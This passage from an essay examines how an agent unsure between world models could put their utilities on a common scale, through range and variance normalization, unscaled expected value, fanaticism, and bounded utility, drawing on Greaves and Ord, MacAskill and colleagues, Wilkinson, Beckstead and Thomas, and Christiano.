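If the agent divides Y into two equally likely worlds that differ only in the colour of a distant star, a policy picked at random may act well under the redder star and badly under the bluer one, so its results partly cancel out. This halves the second model's variance, so the rule multiplies that model's normalized utilities by √2. With 100 equally likely colours, the factor would be 10. The second model would gain influence even though the agent had learned nothing about that model's probability or stakes.

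### Where the weights on policies come from

MacAskill and colleagues reply that variance normalization needs a measure, which assigns the options weights that add up to 1. Splitting an option in two also splits its weight, so the variance stays the same. If each of the ten policies has a weight of 1/10, the three kinds have weights of 5/10, 4/10 and 1/10, and policy 10 wins by 1.33 to 1.2 on either list. As long as the variance is finite, a measure can also extend the rule to infinitely many options and to many theories with no best or worst option.

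This makes the answer consistent but doesn't determine it. Someone who started with three kinds of policy and gave each a weight of 1/3 would choose one of policies 1 to 5, and subdividing the kinds later wouldn't change that. If policies 1 to 5 have a combined weight of one half, policy 10 wins whenever its weight is below about 0.127.

Policy 10 wins more decisively as its weight falls. At a weight of one in a million, it scores 400, against 1.2 for policies 1 to 5. One defense is that the expansive model then has no influence on almost all other choices. But a model can then have equal influence over all decisions taken together and still dominate a particular one, even when the agent's credence in it is well below one half. Under range normalization, a model's contribution to the difference between two policies can never exceed the agent's credence in that model.

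So the weights matter a great deal. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would give to facing various options before it had any evidence. They avoid its current probabilities because the scale would then change as the agent learned more. On one view of probability, the prior is just a psychological fact about the agent, and on another, rational standards constrain it. They don't choose between these views, so two agents with the same models and credences could have different scales.

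Armstrong considers weighting policies by their complexity. This might help with the distant star, because a policy that responds to its colour takes longer to describe and could receive less weight. A commenter on his post preferred to pick a model at random according to the agent's credences and use the best policy under that model, as in the random dictator baseline. In the ten-policy example, this gives policies 1 to 5 a combined weight of 0.6 and policy 10 a weight of 0.4. Both models then have a standard deviation of about 0.49 of their range, and policies 1 to 5 win by 1.22 to 0.82. This 3 to 2 ratio matches the odds on the models, so this version avoids the double counting that affected Armstrong's rule. However, the weights depend on the credences, so the scale changes whenever the credences do.

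### When the models disagree about the options

World models make the weights harder to choose. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord assume that the agent's credence in options is independent of its credence in theories. That seems reasonable for moral theories, since whether lying is wrong doesn't affect which choices the agent will face. But a world model largely describes which situations can arise. An expansive model might imply that the agent will often face choices affecting thousands of lives, and a compact one that it never will.

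The agent could average the two models' predictions and use one set of weights for both. The compact model's scale would then depend partly on options that cannot exist if that model is true. The agent could instead use separate weights for each model, based on the options that model predicts. But then each model would have the same variance over a different set of decisions, and it is much less clear that the models would have equal influence.

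The shared list of policies avoids some of this trouble, but two policies can still be duplicates in one model and not in another. In de Blanc's short corridor, an agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times always senses the right end, while in the long corridor it senses neither end. Two policies that differ only in what the agent does if it senses neither end after those moves are therefore identical in the short corridor, but can lead to different results in the long one.

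An agent removing duplicate policies could safely merge only those that are identical under every model. If it then weighted the remaining policies equally, adding a third model could separate policies it had merged. This might change the relative scale of the first two models, even if the agent gave the third almost no credence.

Another commenter on Armstrong's post saw a practical advantage in variance, which an agent can estimate from a random sample of policies. Finding the best and worst of all possible policies is often intractable, and an adversary might exploit the search. But sampling is unreliable when a model's variance comes mostly from rare policies. If policy 10 has a weight of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 policies will almost certainly miss it, and the expansive model will appear to give every policy the same value.

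### Exaggerated preferences

When the utility functions belong to different people, a rule may give those people a reason to misreport their preferences. Armstrong credits Cotton-Barratt with showing that variance normalization resists this in certain circumstances, where a person doesn't know what the other utility functions will be.

The voting-power calculation suggests why. A person's chance of tipping a choice depends on the difference in utility she reports, but her gain from tipping it depends on the true difference. Under the same ignorance assumptions, her expected gain is proportional to the covariance between her reported and true utilities. If the rule fixes the variance of her report, she does best by reporting a rescaled copy of her true utilities.

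Suppose a voter's true utilities for three candidates are 0, 0.6 and 1. Under range normalization, reporting 0, 1 and 1 raises her expected gain by about 5 per cent. Under variance normalization, the same exaggeration lowers it by about 8 per cent, because raising the middle score gives less weight to the other differences she cares about.

This protection depends on ignorance. Armstrong notes that lying can sometimes benefit the liar under any normalization that lets more than one utility function count and never chooses an outcome when another is better for everyone. Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, reportedly objected that real voters do not share beliefs about which outcomes are likely, and that variance normalization encourages a particularly bad kind of strategic voting. His objections come from a second-hand account that does not give his full argument.

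One possible reason is that a voter who knows which two candidates can win needs only her scores for those two. With 100 candidates, she can give one leader the highest score, the other the lowest, and everyone else a score halfway between. After variance normalization, the two leaders are √200, or about 14, standard deviations apart. Under range normalization, the most she could do is place one leader at the top of the scale and the other at the bottom.

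MacAskill and colleagues argue that tactical voting is not a problem for moral uncertainty, because theories are not agents and cannot conceal their rankings. A person who misstates a theory deceives only herself, and the same is true of an agent that wrote the utility functions for its own world models. But an agent that gets its models and utility functions from rival experts depends on their honesty, and an expert who knew which two policies were in contention could exaggerate the difference between them.

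## Letting the model with the largest stakes decide

Range and variance normalization both limit how much influence a model can gain by having more at stake. An agent could instead weight the unnormalized utilities by its credences and pick the policy with the highest total. This requires the utilities to share a unit, so suppose again that the numbers in the ten-policy example stand for lives. The agent then picks policy 10 whenever its credence in the expansive model is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. The threshold is 3/8 under variance normalization and 1/2 under range normalization.

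### Why the size of the stakes should count

In everyday decisions, people often act on the less likely possibility because more is at stake if it happens. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, give the example of people who sensibly insure their homes although they think the chance of ever claiming is well under 1 per cent. Suppose insurance costs £300 and there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a fire that would destroy a £200,000 house. Going without insurance has an expected cost of £1,000, so the owner should pay the £300.

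Suppose she treats "fire" and "no fire" as two models and rescales their utilities to the same range. Insurance is the best option in one model and the worst in the other, so she would buy it only if she thought a fire more likely than not. Rescaling discards the reason to buy insurance, which is that a fire would lose her far more than the premium. If a single utility function applies in two world models, uncertainty between them is also ordinary uncertainty about facts, and rescaling their utilities would be the same mistake.

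Giving each hypothesis equal say also looks less fair once we consider the people affected. Range normalization divided the expansive model's utilities by 1,000, so each of the thousand people whom policy 10 might save counts for a thousandth as much as the one person whom policies 1 to 5 might save, simply because the thousand are in danger together. A hypothesis has no interests, so giving it little influence doesn't wrong it. If fairness matters here, we owe it to the people, and that favours leaving the utilities unscaled.

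Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, makes a related complaint about normalizing moral theories. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to people in poverty and in Dudeism, a self-styled religion that mainly teaches people to take it easy. It seems clear that she should put far more time and money into helping others than into leisure, but normalizing gives the two views equal weight.

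The opposite view is more convincing when the hypotheses represent people. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The robot can see one collapsed person in the right room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are trapped in the left room. It has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian view, because the vast majority of its stakeholders support that view, and 0.01 in a view based on duties. The utilitarian view values the left room at −1 and the right at −2, while the duty-based view values the left at −10,000 and the right at −1,000. The weighted sums are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right, although the view held by most of its stakeholders favours the left.

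These stakeholders could reasonably say that the robot had ignored them. But if an agent's credences measure its evidence about the world, nobody is ignored in this way when an unlikely model determines the agent's choice.

### How the total view comes to dominate

Philosophers call it swamping when a theory's stakes are so large that it dominates an expected-value sum even at low credence. Greaves and Ord show how this happens in population ethics, for example between the total and average views.

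Suppose N people have an average wellbeing of 100, and we could add one person with a wellbeing of 40. On the total view, this is an improvement of 40 however many people already exist. On the average view, it is a loss of 60/(N + 1), which is about 5.5 if there are ten people and less than a hundred-millionth if there are 8 billion. If the scale between the views does not change with the population, any credence above zero in the total view is enough for it to determine the choice once the population is large enough. This is the reverse of a common intuition, which Greaves and Ord trace to Thomas Hurka, that adding people with below-average lives improves a small population but makes a large one worse.

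Swamping happens for a different reason when the choice affects how many people will live in the future. The total view's stakes grow without limit as the possible population grows, while the stakes of rival views stay below some fixed amount. Greaves and Ord assess whether real populations are large enough for this to matter. They compare the total view with a person-affecting view, which counts only the wellbeing of people who already exist, and assume that both views place equal value on a benefit to an existing person.

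In one case, humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century who each live for 100 years. The present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime wellbeing. The future contains 10,000 generations, so the expected benefit is a tenth of one generation's wellbeing, and the sacrifice is a thousandth. The total view's net gain is 99 times the person-affecting view's loss. The total view determines the choice if it has more than about 1 per cent as much credence as the person-affecting view.

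In another case, present people give up 10 per cent of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The settlements add as much wellbeing as a billion years of life on Earth, while present people lose as much as ten years' worth. The gain is 100 million times the loss, so the total view could determine the choice at a credence of about 1 in 100 million.

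The view that dominates need not be the total view. On a critical-level view, adding a person is good only if her wellbeing is above some level α. In an expected-value sum, a credence of 40 per cent in the total view and 10 per cent in a critical-level view is equivalent to 50 per cent in a critical-level view with level α/5. If this combined level were high and future people would have mediocre lives, swamping would count against a large population.

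These calculations all depend on the scale. Greaves and Ord find that if a principle of equal say sets the scale instead, swamping is much harder to produce and occurs only under some of the rules.

### Insurance or Pascal's mugging

A theory with large enough stakes can decide a choice even when its credence is very low. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong considers a theory he calls exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. Suppose we can create a thousand people with a utility of 10 each or ten thousand with a utility of 0.1 each. The total and average views both favour the thousand. On the exponential theory, the thousand are worth about 10³⁰² and the ten thousand about 2 × 10³⁰⁰⁹. If we add the theories' values without adjustment, the exponential theory decides the choice even at a credence of one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. The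 value it assigns doubles with each extra person if average utility stays the same, so adding 333 people would offset a fall in its credence by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰.

Similarly, even a credence of 0.0001 per cent in the near-ban on lying is enough to forbid lying to save billions of people. Lying to save a billion people would be justified only if that credence fell below about one in 10⁹¹, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could make anyone so confident that the near-ban is wrong.

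These cases resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment published by Nick Bostrom. An unarmed mugger asks a woman for her wallet and promises to use secret powers to provide any finite amount of utility she requests in return. Suppose the wallet is worth 1 unit to her, and her credence in the promise is one in 10²⁰. If she asks for more than 10²⁰ units, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it. Most people think she should keep it.

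Greaves and Ord accept that expected value seems to go wrong here. They also think it absurd that a tiny credence that setting cats on fire for fun is good could justify doing it. But they don't think such cases justify abandoning expected value, since it works well for insurance and other moderate risks. They think their extinction and settlement cases are more like insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 per cent credence in the total view and there is nothing repugnant about preventing extinction.

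Expected value also ranks any population of flourishing people below some enormous population with lives barely above the combined critical level, however low the credence in critical-level views (which include the total view). They are less comfortable with this implication, which they consider much closer to Pascal's mugging. They also accept that someone might reasonably reject expected value across moral theories because of the realistic cases alone.

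Policy 10 is an insurance case by their standard at its original credence of 40 per cent, and arguably still is at 1 per cent. Following a model with large stakes becomes suspicious only when the model's credence is extremely low, so a person can reject Pascal's mugging and still choose policy 10.

### When the rest of the world is large

Swamping matters only if the theories disagree. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that some disagreements disappear when the background population, the people or animals whom the choice doesn't affect, is large enough. Additive theories of value, such as the total view, add up a separate contribution from each individual. Non-additive theories, such as the average view, don't, but with a large enough background population many of them rank options as additive theories do.

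Suppose 10 billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. We can raise them all to 2 or create a trillion new people at 1.5. On the average view, the first option is better because it gives an average of 2 instead of just under 1.5. Now add a background of 10¹⁵ individuals with an average wellbeing of 0. The first option raises the overall average by about 0.00001 and the second by about 0.0015. The second gain is about 150 times as large, the same ratio as on the total view.

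To see why, write n for the number of people in the group that the choice affects and m for their average wellbeing. If the background has N members with an average of c, the overall average exceeds c by

n(m − c)/(n + N).

When N is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option. The average view therefore ranks options by n(m − c), as a critical-level view with its level at c would. How large the background must be depends on which options we compare. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for egalitarian views, some of which come to resemble prioritarianism. They argue that real backgrounds may be large enough to matter, since Earth alone has held quintillions of insects and other animals at any time in its recent history.

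A large future population can therefore win without swamping, because someone certain of the average view may favour it too. But this depends on how well off the background population is. If its average wellbeing were 2, adding a trillion people at 1.5 would count as a loss on the average view, and the conflict with the total view would remain. In Greaves and Ord's calculations, a large background population doesn't affect the person-affecting view, which still gives no value to the new people.

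Applied to world models, the formula also implies that a smaller world can have more at stake than a larger one, a consequence Tarsney and Thomas do not draw. Suppose an agent values average wellbeing and is unsure whether the background of 10¹⁵ exists. Raising the 10 billion people from 1 to 2 increases the average by 1 if they are alone, but by only about 0.00001 if the background exists. The smaller world then has about 100,000 times as much at stake and swamps the larger one. Whether a model is expansive therefore depends on the utility function as well as the size of the world.

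### Universes larger than this one

For a total utilitarian, a larger world usually means larger stakes. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai asks whether there might be much more to gain than the good lives our own universe could support. He considers the physicist Max Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, on which every mathematical structure exists. If something like this is true, many simulations of our universe may be running in universes with far more computing power.

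Dai suggests that we might be able to leave some of these simulations. We could exploit a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or they might let us out of kindness or for company. We might also influence a universe that doesn't simulate us, if superintelligent beings there can work out what we will decide and act on it. He imagines a superintelligence descended from us using some of our universe's resources to search for these larger universes and work out how best to affect them.

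In a compact world model, our actions affect only this universe, while in an expansive model they also affect a much larger one. If the larger universe could support 10¹⁰⁰ times as many good lives, and our decisions could determine whether those lives existed, an unadjusted sum of expected utilities across the models would favour trying to influence it even if our credence in the expansive model were only about one in 10¹⁰⁰.

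Dai considers the objection that this is a form of Pascal's mugging and replies that he isn't sure. Solving Pascal's mugging might also show that we shouldn't try to leave our simulation, but he doesn't find the analogy close enough to make this very likely. He adds that he isn't recommending the equivalent of paying the mugger, but wants to put our civilization in a position to work out the right answer, mainly by improving its philosophical competence. He sees advanced AI as the best opportunity for this, if it can help correct its users' philosophical mistakes instead of just deferring to them.

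This is a good reason not to act on the expansive model yet. But it limits the agent's commitment only if inquiry takes few resources. On an unadjusted sum, the value of finding the right answer also grows with the stakes, so the same reasoning could justify the agent devoting nearly all of its resources to inquiry.

### When a model contains infinite value

If policy 10 saved infinitely many lives under the expansive model, its expected value would be infinite at any credence above zero, because infinity times any positive probability is infinity. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving those lives would have the same expected value as a certainty.

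MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain of utilitarianism but has a small credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so lying has an expected value of minus infinity. But he should also give some credence to a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong, so not lying has an expected value of minus infinity too. In real life, he would have some credence that each option was infinitely right and some that it was infinitely wrong. Each option's expected value would then involve subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined, so Doug could not use expected value to choose between them.

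World models can cause the same problem without any absolute moral rules. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of an infinitely good heaven that admits only people who go to church. Assigning such hypotheses zero credence would avoid the problem, but it would require certainty that no evidence could ever change one's mind. Their main reply is that decision theory already has this problem under ordinary uncertainty, so it is not a specific objection to weighing moral theories. That reply doesn't help an agent who is unsure between world models, because this uncertainty is partly of the ordinary kind.

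They also note that Doug's problem depends on the scale. If he assumes that a lie is equally bad on both views, rather than that a life is equally valuable, then saving lives matters infinitely more under utilitarianism than under the absolute ban, and he should lie. Splitting his credence between the two scales can also favour lying, even if he finds the equal-life scale more plausible.

Baker considers two other repairs. An agent could subtract each option's chance of infinite harm from its chance of infinite benefit and choose the option with the highest result. But it would then accept nearly certain extreme suffering on an enormous scale for a slightly better chance of infinite value, even when the alternative is a guaranteed, astronomical but finite good. The agent could instead use surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole and subtracting the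 quantity from itself gives zero. The agent could then compare infinite options, but any ordinary positive probability of infinite value would still outweigh every finite amount.

### The argument for accepting fanaticism

Some philosophers accept that tiny chances of enormous value should sometimes decide what we do. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) begins with a choice between donating $2,000 to save one person from malaria for certain and donating it to research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research could allow infinitely many happy lives if the universe has the right structure. It probably does not, but the donor cannot be sure which world model is true.

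Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a probability ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Expected value has this property whenever value has no upper limit, since any V above v/ε is large enough. Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism even without assuming expected value.

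Suppose that a 99 per cent chance of saving ten lives is better than saving one for certain. Suppose also that it is always better to accept a 1 per cent reduction in whatever probability we have in return for ten times as much value. After 22,911 such trades, the probability is below one in 10¹⁰⁰ and the value is a finite 10²²⁹¹¹ lives. If "better than" is transitive, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, we have to reject transitivity or claim that at some point no increase in value, however large, can compensate for a 1 per cent reduction in probability.

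Another argument supposes a probability threshold of one in a million. Below it, no amount of value is worth giving up a life that would certainly be saved, but at any higher probability some amount is. If multiplying all the values by the same number never changes a comparison, the threshold must be the same for every amount of value. A chance of 0.9999 in a million of saving any number of lives could then never be better than a chance of 1.0001 in a million of saving just one, which is absurdly sensitive to a tiny difference in probability. The alternative is to let the threshold depend on scale, so that choices that differ only in scale can have different answers.

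Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism must let distant events affect her decisions, even events she cannot change. *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* discusses his argument and uses the example of what happened in ancient India. It seems odd that a donor should need to know how well people lived there before choosing a charity. Worse, she may have to prefer the gamble while she is unsure about the past, even though she knows she would prefer the safe option whatever she discovered.

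He admits that fanaticism is highly counterintuitive, but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

These arguments concern gambles whose outcomes already have values on one scale. They apply to world models that share a utility function, but they don't show that two separate functions have a common unit. An agent could fully accept fanaticism and still have to choose a common scale for those functions.

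### The most extreme model always wins

*Against being fanatical* describes the debate as a conflict between very unintuitive conclusions and very obvious axioms. Baker thinks the conclusions are bad enough to count heavily against any rule that implies them. He argues that if maximizing expected value is correct and fanatical, looking for hypotheses with higher stakes becomes a top priority. We would have to consider larger and larger infinities, turn from philosophy to comparative religion and mysticism, and then live by whichever infinite-stakes theory prevailed.

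Even with finite stakes, the search may never reach a stable answer. Suppose an agent choosing between policies A and B keeps thinking of new world models. Each has half the credence of the one before and three times the stakes, and the models alternate in which policy they favour.

| Model | Credence | Better policy | Stakes | Credence × stakes | Policy ahead so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | A | 3 | 1.5 | A, by 1.5 |
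| 2 | 1/4 | B | 9 | 2.25 | B, by 0.75 |
| 3 | 1/8 | A | 27 | 3.38 | A, by 2.63 |
| 4 | 1/16 | B | 81 | 5.06 | B, by 2.44 |

The credences add up to 1 in the limit, but the expected difference between A and B does not converge. Every new model reverses the choice, so the agent's decision depends on when it stops adding models. Adding them in a different order could keep either policy ahead for any chosen number of steps. Wilkinson's argument does not remove this difficulty, because it compares gambles that each have one possible prize and does not supply an expected value when the sum fails to converge.

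The ranking would be stable if credence fell fast enough as stakes rose. If each credence were a quarter of the previous one instead of half, the products of credence and stakes would shrink and their sum would converge. Baker doubts that we have grounds for assigning credences to moral theories this way. If all theories share one scale, two theories can be identical except for the size of their stakes, and the usual grounds for preferring one theory to another then give no reason to favour the one with lower stakes.

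World models have an advantage here, since evidence can count against a claim about how large the universe is. But simplicity does not reliably favour small worlds. Dai mentions universes that could support 3^^^3 human lifetimes. That number is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes, yet it takes only five symbols to write. If an agent's credence in a model depends on how briefly it can describe the model, the stakes can grow far faster than the credence falls. An agent that wants a stable ranking could lower its credence in proportion to the stakes, but wanting one is not evidence that the world is small.

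Someone who rejects fanaticism may still have to act like a fanatic. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* argues that even a 1 in 10 billion credence in fanaticism is enough to require this, because so much more is at stake if fanaticism is correct. This argument treats decision rules as further hypotheses and adds up their stakes, which is the procedure in dispute. Baker suggests that a defender of expected utility could reject that procedure and hold that an agent should follow the correct decision theory even when unsure which one is correct. He leaves open whether that position can be defended.

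## Bounding utility so that no model can dominate

An unlikely model can dominate an expected-value sum only if its stakes can grow enough to make up for its low credence. One response is to give the utility function an upper and a lower limit. If utility stays between 0 and 1, a model with a credence of one in a million can change a policy's expected utility by at most one millionth, however large a universe it describes. State matching imposed such a limit as a side effect, but here the agent or its designer chooses one deliberately.

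### Normalization needs limits too

An agent that uses range normalization still needs to bound utility, because the rule requires a best and a worst policy, and some models have no best one. Suppose policy n saves n lives under the expansive model, for every whole number n. The range is infinite, while the difference between any two policies is finite, so dividing by the range makes every difference 0. The expansive model then has no influence, even though it has the most at stake, and if the compact model has a finite range, it determines every decision, even at a credence of one in a billion.

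Variance normalization works in slightly more cases, because an unbounded function can have a finite variance if its best policies have very little weight. If policy n has a weight of 1/2ⁿ and a utility of n, the variance is 2. If its utility is 2^(n/2) instead, the mean is still only about 2.4, but each policy adds 1 to the average squared utility, so the variance is infinite. The model again has no influence after its utilities are divided by the standard deviation.

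### A utility function that levels off

Suppose an agent values lives and uses the same function in both models,

U(n) = 1 − exp(−n/k),

where n is the number of lives and k is a number the agent chooses. While n is much smaller than k, each life adds about 1/k. Once n is several times k, the function is nearly flat, and it never exceeds 1.

Let k be 10¹⁰ lives. A compact model with 10¹⁰ lives at stake then has a bounded value of 1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 0.63, and an expansive model with 10⁵⁰ lives at stake has a value of almost exactly 1. If the agent's credence in the expansive model is 0.1 per cent, that model contributes 0.001 to the decision and the compact model contributes 0.63. Without the bound, the expansive model would dominate the decision, contributing about 10⁴⁷ lives compared with the compact model's 10¹⁰.

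The result depends heavily on k.

| k (lives) | Stakes in the compact model | Stakes in the expansive model | Credence above which the expansive model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 1.00 | 1 | 50 per cent |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.63 | 1 | 39 per cent |
| 10¹² | 0.01 | 1 | 1 per cent |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 per cent |
| 10⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.63 | about 1 in 6 × 10³⁹ |

With a small k, the agent follows the more probable model, as it would under range normalization. With a very large k, it comes close to adding up lives without adjustment. So k is a hidden exchange rate between the models, and the agent still needs a basis for choosing it. A life means the same thing in both models, but that doesn't determine how many lives it takes to use up most of the scale.

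In the ten-policy example, the agent chooses one of policies 1 to 5 only if k is below about 0.91 lives. To do so, it would have to believe that saving one life achieves more than two thirds of all the good that saving lives could ever do. With a plausible bound, policy 10 therefore still ranks first, and a bound matters mainly when stakes are astronomical.

If utility measures different things under the two models, the agent needs a separate k for each. It must then also decide whether to give both utility functions a ceiling of 1, which amounts to range normalization over every conceivable outcome instead of over the available policies.

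### Lives that exist whatever the agent does

The same function can also silence the expansive model. Keep k at 10¹⁰, and suppose the expansive model implies that 10¹² lives exist whatever the agent does. Adding another 10¹⁰ lives then raises utility by

e⁻¹⁰⁰ − e⁻¹⁰¹ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

In a compact model with no other lives, the same addition is worth 0.63. The agent acts as though only the compact model were possible unless its credence in that model falls below about 1 in 3 × 10⁴³. The small model now dominates the large one, and the agent needs as much evidence to overcome this as it would have needed to ignore a Pascal's mugger promising an astronomical number of lives.

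Bounding utility can encourage agents to bet on remote possibilities, which it was supposed to prevent. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a utopia with a well-documented history of good lives, whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that an earlier generation hid a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the accepted history is true. Another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. An agent with bounded utility may prefer the second policy, because if the accepted history is true, the world is already near the upper limit of utility and the first policy adds almost nothing.

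A lower limit on utility is even harder to defend than an upper limit. If 10¹² lives of agony bring the world close to the lower limit, another 10⁵⁰ make it barely worse. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate.

### Bounding the difference the agent makes

An agent could avoid this dependence by applying the bound to the difference it makes rather than to the value of the whole world. Adding 10¹⁰ lives would then be worth 0.63 whether the world already held none or 10¹². Since policies are the same in every model, the agent can measure differences from a default policy, such as doing nothing.

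*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) argues that caring about the difference one makes can conflict with caring about how good the world is. When combined with risk aversion in a natural way, concern for the difference one makes leads to preferences that violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level.

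For example, suppose an agent uses the function above for gains and gives a loss of the same size the same score with a minus sign. The agent faces three equally likely possibilities, and the numbers are in billions of lives.

| | First possibility | Second possibility | Third possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Act | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Difference made | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| Score | 0.86 | −0.63 | −0.63 |

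Both policies give the same chances of 0, 10 and 20 billion lives, but acting has an average score of −0.13. The agent would refuse to act even if acting saved one extra life in every possibility, which would make acting stochastically dominant.

Greaves and colleagues also show that these preferences can lead to collective defeat, where a group does worse because each member follows them. Suppose 1,000 agents can each add 10 billion lives for certain or take an independent 50 per cent chance of adding 30 billion. The certain option scores 0.63 and the gamble 0.48, so they all choose the certain option and add 10 trillion lives in total. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have added about 15 trillion.

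*Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs, including treating gains and losses more symmetrically and not always taking inaction as the default. Another is to sort each policy's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them. In the example, this would pair worst with worst and best with best, so the agent would see no difference between the policies. But if the three possibilities were rival world models, the agent could sort their outcomes only if it could already tell whether an outcome in one model was better than one in another, which would require the common scale it was trying to find.

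### Timid, reckless or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has an unwelcome feature. They use a series of trades like the one in Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism, but leave open which step to reject. In their example, a devil gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life, then offers trades that each multiply the years by 10 but cut the probability of getting them by 0.1 per cent.

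A theory is timid if, however strictly we define "slight", there is some slight fall in the probability of a prize that no larger prize can make up for. Consider a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the probability of winning in return for a larger prize. A theory that is not timid accepts every trade if the prizes grow fast enough. If it is also transitive, it prefers the last prospect to the first, so it is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical in Wilkinson's sense. Every theory is therefore timid, reckless or non-transitive.

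An agent that maximizes expected value can avoid recklessness only by putting an upper limit on value, so choosing a bound means accepting timidity. Suppose the devil offers lives saved instead of years, starting with one life, and the agent uses the function with k = 10¹⁰. It accepts the first eleven trades and refuses the twelfth, so it gives up a chance to save another 900 billion lives to avoid a 0.1 per cent cut in the probability of saving 100 billion.

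Its defender might reply that a slightly lower chance of saving 100 billion lives is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. In an improved version, 99 per cent of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1 per cent save 999, one fewer than before. Repeating the improvement 1,000 times produces a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, with nobody saved in the other 1 per cent of wins. A theory that is timid about this case denies that the final raffle is better than the first, so it must deny that one of the steps is an improvement or give up transitivity.

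Recklessness has problems too. The St Petersburg gamble has a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of yielding 4, a 1/8 chance of yielding 8 and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the expected utility is infinite even though every possible result is finite. Someone who played the gamble would trade any result for a new, unplayed gamble. Beckstead and Thomas show that any transitive reckless theory allows similar gambles, even if it doesn't use expected utility, unless it denies that an option is at least as good overall when its result is at least as good in every case.

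A reckless agent must also prefer any chance of an infinite prize to any certain finite one, since it would already prefer the same chance of a large enough finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible and must divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably devote nearly everything to the search and continue even as they became more certain that it would fail.

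Beckstead and Thomas don't examine the third option, non-transitivity, in detail. They aren't inclined to accept it, but they think a reader could reasonably become more confident in it after seeing the problems with the other two.

### A lottery that is better than itself

Christiano, in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, reaches a contradiction without assuming a utility function or even transitivity. He uses three conditions:

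- An agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
- There is an endless series of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, in which a coin flip between X₀ and the next outcome is always better than the current one for certain.
- Replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better.

Suppose a lottery gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with 1/4, X₂ with 1/8 and so on. We then replace each prize with a coin flip between X₀ and the next outcome in the series. Each flip is better than the prize it replaces, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But half of all the flips give X₀, so its probability is still 1/2. X₁ now comes from half of the cases that used to give X₀, so its probability is still 1/4, and every later prize also keeps its old probability. The two lotteries are therefore identical, which contradicts the conclusion that the new one is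 better.

In a stronger version, the outcomes alternate between good and bad, as in the earlier series of world models, where each model has half the credence of the one before and three times the stakes. Suppose policy B is to do nothing and is worth 0 under every model. Policy A then contributes 1.5, −2.25, 3.38, −5.06 and so on. If we group the first model with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every group has a negative total, so A seems worse than doing nothing. If we leave the first model by itself and group the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, every total is positive, so A seems better. The agent can avoid the contradiction only by denying that a lottery made up entirely of bad lotteries must be bad, or that one made up entirely of good lotteries must be good.

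Each way out has a cost.

| Way out | Cost |
|---|---|
| Bound utility | The agent becomes timid, and lives it cannot affect change its decisions |
| Treat all infinitely good prospects as incomparable | Doubling the chance of every good world counts for nothing |
| Ignore small probabilities | Combining several lotteries can reverse a preference |
| Allow unlimited value in one direction only | The asymmetry is hard to justify, and infinitely good (or bad) prospects remain incomparable |
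| Allow only prospects with a finite expected utility | The agent may have to rule out its own credences |
| Stop representing uncertainty with probabilities | The agent needs a new decision theory |

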